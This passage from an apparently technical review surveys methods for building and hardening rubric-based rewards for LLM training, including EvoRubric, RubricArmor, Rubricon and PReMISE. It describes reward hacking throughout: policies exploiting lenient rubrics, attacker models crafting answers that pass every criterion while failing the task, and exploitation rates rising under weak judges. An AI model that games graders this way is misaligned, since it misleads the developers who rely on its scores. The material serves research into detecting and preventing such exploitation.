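Ding and colleagues also trained a version without a prepared rubric to test whether the generator can learn without one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with all training prompts taken from HealthBench. The two medical columns show the average share of available points earned, and the FollowBench column shows the share of instructions for which the model satisfied every constraint.

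| Model | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 |
| Fine-tuned starting point | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 |
| Fixed prepared rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 |

Without the prepared rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but fell well below the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. The comparison has several confounds, so it does not prove that the anchor prevents this decline.

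This version changed two rewards at once. It dropped the alignment reward and measured the improvement from revision on the generator's own rubric. The second change makes the reward circular, because a model can usually satisfy a criterion once it appears in the prompt, as the *RuACT* experiment showed. Almost any criterion would therefore appear constructive when revisions are scored against it. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

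The physicians' rubrics alone did not prevent a drop in scores, since the policy trained on fixed copies of them also scored below the untrained model. Some of the loss came before reinforcement learning, during fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the version without prepared rubrics lost about 4 points on each of the two benchmarks, while the full method gained about 15.

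The ablations are better evidence of what the anchor does. Ding and colleagues removed the generator's rewards one at a time, and then all of them, which left the generator frozen. Every resulting policy scored at least 46.64 on RaR-Medicine and 45.15 on FollowBench. Removing the alignment reward therefore can't by itself explain the much lower scores of 41.70 and 34.47 when the generator was trained without a prepared rubric. On these two benchmarks, training it that way was also worse than leaving it frozen.

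The gains were smaller with Qwen3-8B. EvoRubrics scored 61.71 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 57.26 for fixed prepared rubrics, and 63.01 on FollowBench, compared with 58.31. The researchers tested the version without prepared rubrics only on the 4-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the scores may partly reflect its biases. Training took 60.5 hours with the full method and 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics.

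### A frozen checker and agreement between rubrics

Despite its name, *EvoRubric* is a different project from EvoRubrics, and it doesn't require a human-written rubric. A single model plays both roles. It writes eight responses to a prompt, reads them, and then writes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning checks each criterion and rejects it if it has one of six faults. In the medical version, a criterion fails if it:

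- conflicts with medical facts
- demands something impractical or impossible to verify
- duplicates an existing base criterion
- rewards generic advice
- rewards length for its own sake
- requires an irrelevant format

Because the checker is frozen, its standards can't drift with the policy. A second frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the responses on the criteria that pass. Let $f$ be the share of proposed criteria that the checker accepts, and $d$ the share of accepted criteria on which the responses differ. Apart from penalties for format and length, the generator's reward is

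$$R=f+fd+f\max(\rho,0),$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the rubric's scores agree with those from the other rubrics for the same prompt.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, the checker accepts eight, and six of those separate the responses. With $\rho=0.5$, the reward is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. Without the two rejected criteria, the reward would be 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25. The formula discourages invalid criteria but doesn't reward coverage, because one safe criterion that separates the responses can score as high as ten such criteria.

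To calculate $\rho$ for a rubric, the method averages the scores from the other rubrics and correlates those averages with the rubric's own scores. A rubric with a correlation of 0.2 or less doesn't affect the policy's reward and can't add criteria to the memory. This can remove an eccentric rubric or the only good one.

For example, suppose there are four replies to the parent. Three rubrics reward a long list of causes and score the replies 1, 1, 0 and 0. The fourth rewards urgent-care advice and scores them 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each list rubric correlates at 0.90 with its peers, while the urgent-care rubric correlates at −0.58. If the checker had accepted the list criterion, the method would have discarded the useful rubric. All four rubrics come from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. *EvoRubric* acknowledges that "consensus itself does not establish correctness".

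The memory keeps up to ten criteria per prompt for the next time the prompt comes up. The method can add criteria only from the rubric with the highest agreement. It removes saturated criteria, then the oldest ones if more than ten remain. A separate set of base criteria, which the frozen model wrote before training, never changes.

The table shows the results of removing each component from the medical version of Qwen3-8B. The figures are averages over three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the responses.

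| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Full method | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without reward for separating responses | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without peer agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| Without training the generator | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| Without memory | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| Without the checker | 43.13 | 47.81 |

Removing the reward for separation lowered the HealthBench score the most, to 38.92. This was almost the same as the 38.89 from fixed rubrics, so checking validity alone was not enough to make the changing rubric worthwhile.

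Removing the checker lowered the score by only 2.0 points on HealthBench, which supplied the training prompts, but by 5.9 on LLMEval-Med, a separate benchmark in Chinese. On LLMEval-Med, the policy ended up scoring below the untrained model. Removing the prepared rubrics from EvoRubrics produced a similar pattern. In both cases, testing only on a benchmark close to the training data would have missed most of the harm.

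Peer agreement also helped, despite its weakness in principle. Removing it lowered the scores by 4.3 and 3.6 points, perhaps because the correlation filters out rubrics whose scores are mostly noise.

Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the memory for 20 prompts after each pass through the data. The table shows the share of criteria that the majority considered invalid.

| Version | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
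|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the checker | 1.08% | 2.01% | 4.52% | 5.10% |
| Without the checker | 12.08% | 24.24% | 33.12% | 39.06% |

At the end of training, 8 of 157 criteria were invalid with the checker, compared with 75 of 192 without it. The difference is large, but the sample has only 20 prompts, and criteria for the same prompt may share a fault. Factual conflicts were the most common fault in both versions.

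The share of invalid criteria rose even with the checker. The generator may have gradually learned which bad criteria the checker accepts, but the counts are too small to establish this. The memory also became more repetitive. The share of its criteria that were valid, distinct and not already in the base rubric fell from 89% after the first pass to 75% after the last.

The checker and the annotators agreed on 78.5% of criteria. Since so few invalid criteria reached the memory, many of the disagreements were probably over valid criteria that the checker rejected. With the larger Qwen3-14B, agreement rose to 81.2% and the final invalid share was 4.32%. A frozen checker is limited by the model it comes from, which here is also the generator's model. If both have learned the same medical error, the checker will accept criteria that contain it.

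The annotators also compared final responses to 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred EvoRubric's response in 48% of cases and that of a version with GPT-4.1 as the rubric writer in 38%. EvoRubric's main advantages were conciseness and relevance, but the GPT-4.1 version more often gave the more complete response. Factual accuracy differed little.

### Testing criteria against correct answers

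In mathematics, developers can use known answers to determine which criteria favour better work. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, do this with a method called RLCER. One model both solves problems and writes criteria for the reasoning that precedes the answer, such as avoiding irrelevant tangents. The method samples several attempts at each problem and counts a criterion as valid only if

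$$\text{corr}(\mathbf{v}_k,\mathbf{z})>0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\text{std}(\mathbf{v}_k)>0.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_k$ contains the verdicts on criterion $k$, and $\mathbf{z}$ shows which attempts reached the correct answer. The first condition tests whether the criterion favors correct attempts, which a measure of spread can't show. The second requires the criterion to separate the attempts. The generator's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus a bonus for using the right format. The policy's reward combines the correctness of the answer with a score for satisfying the valid criteria.

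A threshold of 0.2 is low for a small group of attempts. Suppose half of the 16 attempts are correct, and half meet an irrelevant criterion, such as numbering the steps. The correlation will exceed 0.2 by chance in 31% of such groups. In the other 69%, the criterion has no effect, so the policy would sometimes be rewarded for numbering its steps but never penalized for it. The separate reward for correct answers limits the damage, because a habit that leads to wrong answers would lose the policy more reward than it gained.

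Meeting a criterion can also correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them. For example, correct attempts may have shorter reasoning because the model needs fewer steps when it already knows how to solve the problem. Rewarding brevity could then cut short attempts that need more reasoning. If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is no correlation to measure, so that problem can't help tie the rubric to the task.

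In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues rewarded the policy only for satisfying valid criteria, not directly for correct answers. Its accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks still improved, whereas random rewards did not help. The answer key still determined which criteria counted, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works without one.

With both rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.3 points more on seven benchmarks than a model trained on correctness alone, and the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse on one benchmark, a set of 100 medical questions.

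These gains are modest, but training also affected the generator's criteria. When the generator was rewarded for valid criteria, the average correlation between its criteria and correct answers rose during training, and the criteria became harder for the policy to satisfy. When only the format bonus remained, the correlation stayed flat and the policy satisfied more and more of the criteria. This is direct evidence that an anchor can steer a generator towards criteria associated with good work.

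RLCER can't provide this anchor for the fever prompt, because the prompt has no single correct reply to compare with. Sheng and colleagues leave tasks without verifiable answers to future work.

### Learning from preference labels

Preferences between pairs of answers can guide training when there is no answer key. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) uses them to train Rubric-ARM, the comparison-based reward model that the ReVeR paper tests against its own. One model, the generator, reads a prompt and writes a rubric. A second model, the judge, reads the rubric and two answers, then chooses between the answers. Both models earn a reward when the choice matches the preference label, and the judge earns an extra reward for addressing each criterion in the required format.

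The generator never sees the two answers, so it can't describe the preferred one. But it can still learn the general habits of the people or models that supplied the labels. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, a criterion that favours length would match 60% of the labels without testing anything specific to the task.

Training alternates between the judge and the generator, starting with the judge. Xu and colleagues justify this order by analysing the noise in the generator's updates. For a rubric $r$, let $p(r)$ be the chance that the judge chooses correctly and $u(r)$ the gradient of the rubric's log-probability. The variance of the update is

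$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(r)\bigl(1-p(r)\bigr)\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\right]+\text{Var}_r\bigl(p(r)\,u(r)\bigr).$$

The first term comes from randomness in the judge's choices, and the second comes from differences between rubrics. For a given gradient, the first term is largest when the judge is guessing. If the judge improves first, $p(r)$ moves away from one half and the first term shrinks.

The experiments partly support this order. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across ten tests of reward models with the judge first and 72.4 with the generator first. But most of that difference comes from a single test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4 with the generator first. With either order, Rubric-ARM outperformed the earlier OpenRubrics models, which learned from similar data without reinforcement learning.

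The evidence on policies is contradictory. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and Rubric-ARM, the share of IFEval prompts on which it met every constraint rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. In the ReVeR paper's test, the same combination lowered that share by almost 9 percentage points.

Details of the training may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues compared each response with the policy's most likely response, showed the judge the pair in both orders, and averaged the results. Neither experiment isolates the effect of this setup. Still, the opposite results show that accurately predicting the preferences in a dataset doesn't guarantee a safe reward for training.

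One reason may be that the labels are fixed. Xu and colleagues finish training the generator before the policy starts learning from it, and the labelled pairs come from other models. If the policy develops a new way to get high scores from the judge, the dataset may contain no pair that shows why that behaviour is bad.

### Building pairs from the policy's own outputs

*EvoLM* (2026), whose method also appears under the title *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, keeps the comparisons current by pairing the policy's new responses with stored earlier ones. The policy and the rubric generator take turns learning. The generator earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads a frozen judge to rank a pair correctly, and 0 otherwise. The method uses no human labels for the pairs and no help from a stronger model.

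The judge can be as small as 0.6 billion parameters. A weak judge needs more guidance than a capable one, so a useless rubric should earn the reward less often.

EvoLM's trained policy averaged 69.5 across twelve benchmarks for reasoning, coding, knowledge and instruction following, compared with 66.7 with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Training the rubric generator first and then the policy gave 68.4 to 68.7. With the smallest judge, the average was 70.0. In the RACE comparison, EvoLM led GPT-4.1's rubrics by only 0.3 points.

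The trained rubrics often contain the solution to the problem, so the judge only has to check whether a response matches it. This works only if the solution is correct, as with QUBRIC's key points.

Whether such pairs can serve as an anchor depends on which response in each pair counts as better. An answer key could identify the better response to a mathematics problem, but not to the fever prompt. If the newer response automatically counted as better, the generator would be rewarded for criteria that favour whatever had recently changed.

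If the policy began to end its replies by saying that they were complete, newer replies would contain this claim more often. A criterion that rewarded the claim would then usually rank the pairs "correctly", with the newer reply higher, and the policy would make the claim even more often. RACE has a related risk when it requires a new rubric to rank replies in the same order as the old one, because the old rubric may already reward the habit.

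### Permanent criteria beside temporary ones

A simpler safeguard is to keep some criteria permanently and let only the others change, as DR Tulu does with its original rubric. *RubricEM* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the whole process of writing a research report. Its agent plans, searches, reviews its evidence and then writes the answer. For each question, a judge compares several attempts and writes criteria for each of these four stages. It keeps the criteria that still separate the attempts and removes those that no longer do. But the permanent criteria, which come from the training data, apply only to the final answer.

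The first three stages therefore have no permanent criteria of their own, but the answer still influences them. If $R_j$ is the score for stage $j$, the return for stage $k$ is

$$G_k=R_k+\sum_{j>k}\lambda_{k,j}R_j,$$

where $\lambda_{k,j}$ determines how much credit stage $k$ gets for a later stage. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 and leads to an answer that scores 0.4, while another scores 0.7 and leads to an answer that scores 0.9. If the intermediate stages are equal and the plan gets half credit for the answer, the returns differ by 0.05 in favour of the second plan. With no credit for the answer, the first plan would win by 0.2. The permanent criteria can thus correct a misleading criterion for planning, but only if the bad plan also damages the answer.

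The agent also writes criteria for itself while planning. Li and colleagues let the agent use these to organise its work, and the judge can consult them when writing its own criteria, but the agent is never scored against them. Otherwise it could raise its score by setting itself easy goals.

After 1,400 training steps, the 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks of long research tasks, up from 49.2 before reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, which is the same size, scored 53.6. In a shorter controlled comparison, scoring every stage worked better than scoring only the answer, but the comparison didn't measure what the permanent criteria contributed.

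*EvoRubric* gives some evidence on whether experts or the model should write the permanent criteria. With fixed rubrics, the experts' criteria produced a HealthBench score of 41.83, compared with 38.89 for the model's. Adding changing criteria raised the scores to 44.64 with the experts' permanent criteria and 45.13 with the model's, so the experts' advantage disappeared. However, this single benchmark can't show whether the experts' criteria prevented faults that it doesn't measure.

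Permanent criteria preserve requirements, but they don't check the new criteria. In EvoRubric, the permanent and changing parts of the rubric have the same score range, so a response that loses 0.2 on the permanent part can still score higher overall by gaining 0.3 on the changing part. For example, a permanent criterion about urgent care wouldn't stop the policy from adding a list of eight causes.

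### Comparing the anchors

Two of the anchors, correct answers and preference labels, show which response a criterion should favour. A checker evaluates the criterion itself, and permanent criteria preserve requirements that the changing part of the rubric might lose. A method can combine several anchors, as EvoRubric does.

| Anchor | Example | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
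| Prepared rubric | Ding and colleagues | A good rubric for each training prompt | It passes on its own gaps and errors, and a similarity rating can miss a criterion with the wrong sign |
| Frozen checker | *EvoRubric* | A model that can recognise bad criteria | It accepts errors that it shares with the generator and may reject sound criteria |
| Agreement between rubrics | *EvoRubric* | Several rubrics for the same responses | The majority can share an error and exclude the one good rubric |
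| Correct answers | Sheng and colleagues | A known answer, and both right and wrong attempts | Irrelevant criteria can correlate with success by chance or for incidental reasons |
| Preference labels | Xu and colleagues | Pairs of answers with reliable labels | The rubrics can copy biases in the labels, and the pairs may not show the policy's new faults |
| The policy's own outputs | *EvoLM* | A reliable way to decide which response is better | A wrong decision can reinforce the policy's latest habits |
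| Permanent criteria | RubricEM, by Li and colleagues | Sound criteria from the start | They cover only known requirements, and changing criteria can outweigh them |

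## Can deliberately bad answers expose a faulty rubric?

Grading a good answer can show that a rubric is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. A rubric whose only criterion was "mentions the baby's fever" would pass this reference check because any good reply meets it, but almost any bad reply would meet it too. To test for leniency, a developer can write a poor answer that satisfies the rubric's wording and see how it scores.

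| Good answer | Bad answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | These two answers reveal no fault |
| Passes | Passes | The rubric omits a requirement or words one too loosely |
| Fails | Fails | A criterion may be unnecessary or impossible, or the good answer may have a real gap |
| Fails | Passes | The rubric rewards the wrong thing |

The ivermectin rubric in *ImpossibleRubrics* belongs in the last row.

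*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) directly compares the rubric scores of two answers, one that a model writes to exploit the rubric and an honest one that it writes from the task alone. The honest answer is a fairer test because the model can't tailor it to unnecessary criteria in a rubric it hasn't seen. If the exploit scores higher, the model rewrites the question and the rubric, and keeps the new version only if a fresh attempt produces a smaller gap between the scores. But after at most two rounds every task goes into training, even if the exploit still scores higher.

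### Attack, confirmation and repair

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for exploits before training and check each one before they change the rubric. Each round of their method, RubricArmor, has up to five steps:

1. An attacker model reads the task, the rubric and its past attempts. It writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the answer's main defect.
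2. A verifier grades the answer. The attack continues only if every criterion passes.
3. A quality judge reads the task, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the scores. It decides whether the defect is real and whether it does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the defect. The verifier grades the same answer again, which must now fail at least one criterion.
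5. A reviewer checks that the answer fails because of a justified change. It rejects revisions that exclude valid answers, lose sound criteria or add "unsupported obligations".

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

This example of repairing the fever rubric is invented. A bad reply asks for the baby's age and temperature, suggests fluids, uses simple words and says plainly that a fever needs urgent care only after five days. It earns full marks because the first criterion requires a plain statement about urgent care but doesn't specify what makes it correct. The quality judge flags the reply because a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical care.

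The repair model first changes the criterion to "tells the parent to take the baby to an emergency department now". The bad reply now fails, but so does a good reply that explains which babies need urgent care. The reviewer rejects this version because a five-word message about a fever doesn't justify sending every baby to hospital. The second version reads "says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical care".

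| First criterion, worth 5 of 10 points | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejected revision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accepted revision | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The rejected revision lowered the bad reply's score, which is all the fourth step requires. But it left the two replies tied, so training would not have favored the good one. The accepted revision also has a gap, which another round might reveal. A reply could state the rule for young babies and still tell parents of older ones to ignore trouble breathing.

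Counting an attack as successful only if it earns full marks can make a faulty rubric look secure. If two criteria conflict so that no answer can pass both, every attack fails. In a long rubric, a terrible answer might miss one minor criterion and still outscore most honest answers. RubricArmor would count that as a failed attack, but GRPO would reinforce the answer. Comparing the scores of a good and a bad answer avoids both problems.

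### Better rankings and better policies

Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by scoring pairs of answers and counting how often the better one got the higher score, with half credit for ties. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt averaged 70.1% across nine test sets. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Both methods used the same rubric-writing model and the same verifier.

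Two simpler versions suggest that the gain depends on testing actual bad answers. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. When it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defects, and no quality judge checked them, accuracy was 72.8%. The second version changed two things, so the result doesn't show how much the quality judge contributed.

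The gain also varied with the model that wrote and repaired the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by 0.9 points with GLM-5.1, whose initial rubrics were already right 85.4% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval and average scores on HealthBench Hard.

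| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Direct rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
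| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. The improvement on HealthBench Hard is encouraging because training did not use that benchmark's physician-written criteria. However, many of the leads are small and have no error bars. Other methods did better on HealthBench Hard's accuracy measure for two of the three policies.

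Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A policy can improve because its rubrics cover more of the task, even if it still exploits the remaining gaps.

### Two questions for every new criterion

A bad answer usually has several defects, and turning each one into a criterion could fill a rubric with incidental requirements. *Rubricon* addresses this with instructions for the model that writes the new criteria.

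The method begins with sample answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. It drafts five rubrics and scores each criterion by its "strong–weak edge", the share of strong-model answers that pass minus the share of weak-model answers that pass. It keeps the draft with the highest average edge. The edge is reliable only to the extent that the stronger model wrote the better answers.

Rubricon then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirements of the prompt that the rubric missed. It next runs two probes. In the first, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still passes the rubric. In the second, it tries to write an excellent answer that passes. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists what is wrong or missing, and another model call turns the relevant points into criteria.

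Before adding a criterion, the writer has to ask two questions:

- **The negative test:** could an answer meet this criterion and still be wrong about the central question?
- **The inverse test:** could a correct answer that takes another valid route fail it?

If the answer to either question is yes, the writer should drop the criterion or reduce its weight. A related check is that specific content, such as names and numbers, must come from the prompt, ordinary reasoning or common knowledge. Otherwise the judge might reward an invented detail. This check should exclude a criterion that requires the cause of the baby's fever.

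The negative test is strict, because few criteria guarantee a correct answer by themselves. A reply can ask for the baby's age and then give dangerous advice, so the test would limit a criterion about age to the lowest weight. This would stop a bad reply from earning much credit for asking, but it would also understate how much a good reply depends on knowing the age.

Finally, Rubricon removes criteria that weak-model answers pass clearly more often than strong-model answers, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. It then repeats the process of adding and removing criteria once.

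The researchers evaluated the rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight models and comparing the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics on four benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Stage | Average correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Other drafts and the prompt checked | 0.362 | 24.6 |
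| Weak answers probed | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Strong answers probed | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Misleading criteria removed | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round completed | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The weak answers produced the largest gain of any step in the first round. Rubric length alone doesn't explain the final result, since combining all five drafts gave 103 criteria per rubric but a correlation of only 0.402. The best competing method reached 0.393. When the researchers compared rubric scores with human preferences instead, Rubricon led by only half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

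Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.9% on held-out prompts after training on HealthBench prompts with Rubricon's rubrics, compared with 70.8% after training with the best competitor's rubrics. Two other judges found similar gaps. This comparison covers the whole method, so it can't show how much the bad answers contributed.

Removing criteria can also cause problems. In one example, a user's friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. It later removed the criterion, which had penalised a reply that scored higher on physicians' criteria. Removing it makes sense in an emergency, when hesitation could waste time. But the instructions generally discourage criteria that reward saying "I don't know", and honest answers to the tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics* often have to say something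 similar.

### Measuring how easily a rubric can be fooled

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit general rubrics that developers reuse across many prompts. Their audit covers four properties:

- **Structure:** is each criterion clear, consistent and limited to one behaviour?
- **Reliability:** do different judges agree, and do their verdicts survive repetition and rewording?
- **Preference fit:** does the rubric help a judge predict which answer people prefer?
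- **Resistance to exploitation:** can an answer score highly while violating a criterion's intent?

To measure the last property, an attacker writes 500 answers per criterion. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a separate verifier, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each answer scoring 7 or more is an exploit. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all the attacker's answers that score 7 or more and that the verifier labels as exploits.

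The table compares this rate with the agreement among three judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. AgentEval derives its criteria from task descriptions, and the other methods derive theirs from human preferences.

| Rubrics | Agreement between judges | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% |
| PReMISE before repair | 0.53 | 46.4% |
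| PReMISE, repaired with a limit on lost agreement | 0.52 | 36.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired without that limit | 0.49 | 29.9% |

Judges agreed almost equally often with AgentEval and Inverse CAI, but the attacker fooled the judge far more often with Inverse CAI, so high agreement is poor evidence that a rubric is hard to exploit. Roy and colleagues also suspect that the specific wording of their original criteria gave the attacker a precise target, much as Qin and colleagues suggested about their own generated rubrics.

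Some repairs limit when a criterion applies. Others deny credit for certain superficial features or cap the score of an answer with a serious fault. With the limit on lost agreement, these edits cut the fool rate by about a fifth. But accuracy in predicting human preferences barely changed (65.0% before, 64.9% after), so making a rubric harder to exploit didn't make it better at ranking ordinary answers. A separate repair, which kept only criteria that usually favoured the answer people preferred, raised accuracy to 68.6%. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the rubrics.

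### Who decides that an answer is bad?

The quality judge's verdict sets the standard for every repair. RubricArmor uses one model to attack, judge, repair and review, so the same medical error could affect all four steps. If the judge wrongly labels a harmless omission as dangerous, the repaired rubric will penalise good answers for that omission.

This risk seems substantial. In human checks on *PReMISE*, a majority of three annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that its verifier flagged. If a judge with the same precision approved three repairs, and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one repair responded to a false alarm would be 62%. RubricArmor's reviewer might catch some false alarms, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often people agree with its quality judge.

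Roy and colleagues describe their fool rate as a lower bound because a stronger attacker could find more exploits, but the verifier's false alarms inflate the rate. If the verifier's precision was the same before and after the repairs, the share of attacks that were both flagged and real fell from about 34% to 26%. Qin and colleagues found that their results depended even more on the judge. The exploitation rate more than doubled when they changed only the oracle.

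### What the attacker misses

Three failed attacks are weak evidence that a rubric is sound. If an attacking model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in each round, it will miss the flaw in three independent rounds about half the time. In practice the rounds aren't independent, and a flaw the model doesn't recognise may stay hidden no matter how many rounds there are.

One precaution is to test every rubric against the same basic failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses answers that never reach the requested conclusion, fluent answers to a different question, and plausible answers with a wrong conclusion. For the fever prompt, an answer of the first kind might explain what a fever is without telling the parent what to do. These tests are easy to repeat, but they won't reveal a fault specific to one prompt.

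*SibylSense* (2026) trains its attacker instead. A frozen rubric generator draws on a memory of useful criteria, and the method rewards criteria that separate reference answers from a policy's answers. It then trains that policy, the attacker, to exploit the current rubric, and uses the new answers to improve the memory. Like a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker can discover habits that score well without being able to describe them in advance. On two open-ended tasks, the resulting rubrics separated answers better and produced better policies than fixed rubrics did.

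Comparisons with reference answers can also produce faulty criteria. *Rubricon* tried adding criteria for flaws that a model found by comparing answers with an expert's, but dropped them because they tended to require the expert's particular choices. It also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly on HealthBench's own criteria, so the good answers in a paired test need checking too.

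### Longer and stricter rubrics

Each repair closes a gap by adding a requirement or making an existing one more precise. Rubricon's final rubrics were 19% to 82% longer than its initial drafts, depending on the benchmark. Longer rubrics give the judge more chances to fail a good answer by mistake.

RubricArmor avoids most of this growth by rewriting criteria. On JudgeBench, its rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average. But the number of criteria doesn't measure how strict they are, as the rejected fever repair shows. PReMISE also limits the wording, allowing at most 150 words per criterion and two clauses against gaming.

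Accuracy on pairs of answers can't detect every overly strict criterion either, because a criterion that both answers fail leaves their order unchanged. RubricArmor's reviewer looks for such criteria by reading them, but the method never grades a good answer. It also regrades only the latest bad answer, so a new repair could reopen an earlier gap without anyone noticing. A developer could keep one good answer and every confirmed bad one, then grade them all after each revision. With at most seven bad answers and about five criteria, each round would take at most about 40 verdicts.

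## Does grounding stop reward hacking?

Testing a rubric on good and bad answers can reveal its faults, but only a training run shows whether a policy will exploit it. Policies have exploited rubrics even when the criteria were well supported. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, using the criteria physicians had written for those conversations. The training reward rose, but scores from three stronger judges on held-out conversations fell.

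The other medical runs described here used RubricHub, a dataset by Li and colleagues. Its criteria have weaker support than the physicians', but the models that drafted them were given a reference response as well as the prompt.

### Weak and strong judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published a comparison of weak and strong training judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping everything else the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses to 300 held-out prompts on the same criteria.

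The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credited it at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The table also compares the judges with the panel's majority on the untrained model's responses.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate |
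|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

The policy trained with the weak judge first improved and then stalled. On the medical prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, they reached 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

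An exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. If six correct credits and four false ones of equal weight appear between two checkpoints, the rate is 40%. If the policy then has little left to learn and only two correct credits appear alongside four false ones, the rate is 67%. This could explain part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini, but false credits would still make up a growing share of newly awarded credit.

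The better judge made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Across 53,447 false credits, 36.0% went to responses that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% to content that the judge inferred, and 29.4% to content on roughly the right topic.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses. They then calculated how probable each response $o$ was under the policy with and without the rubric in view:

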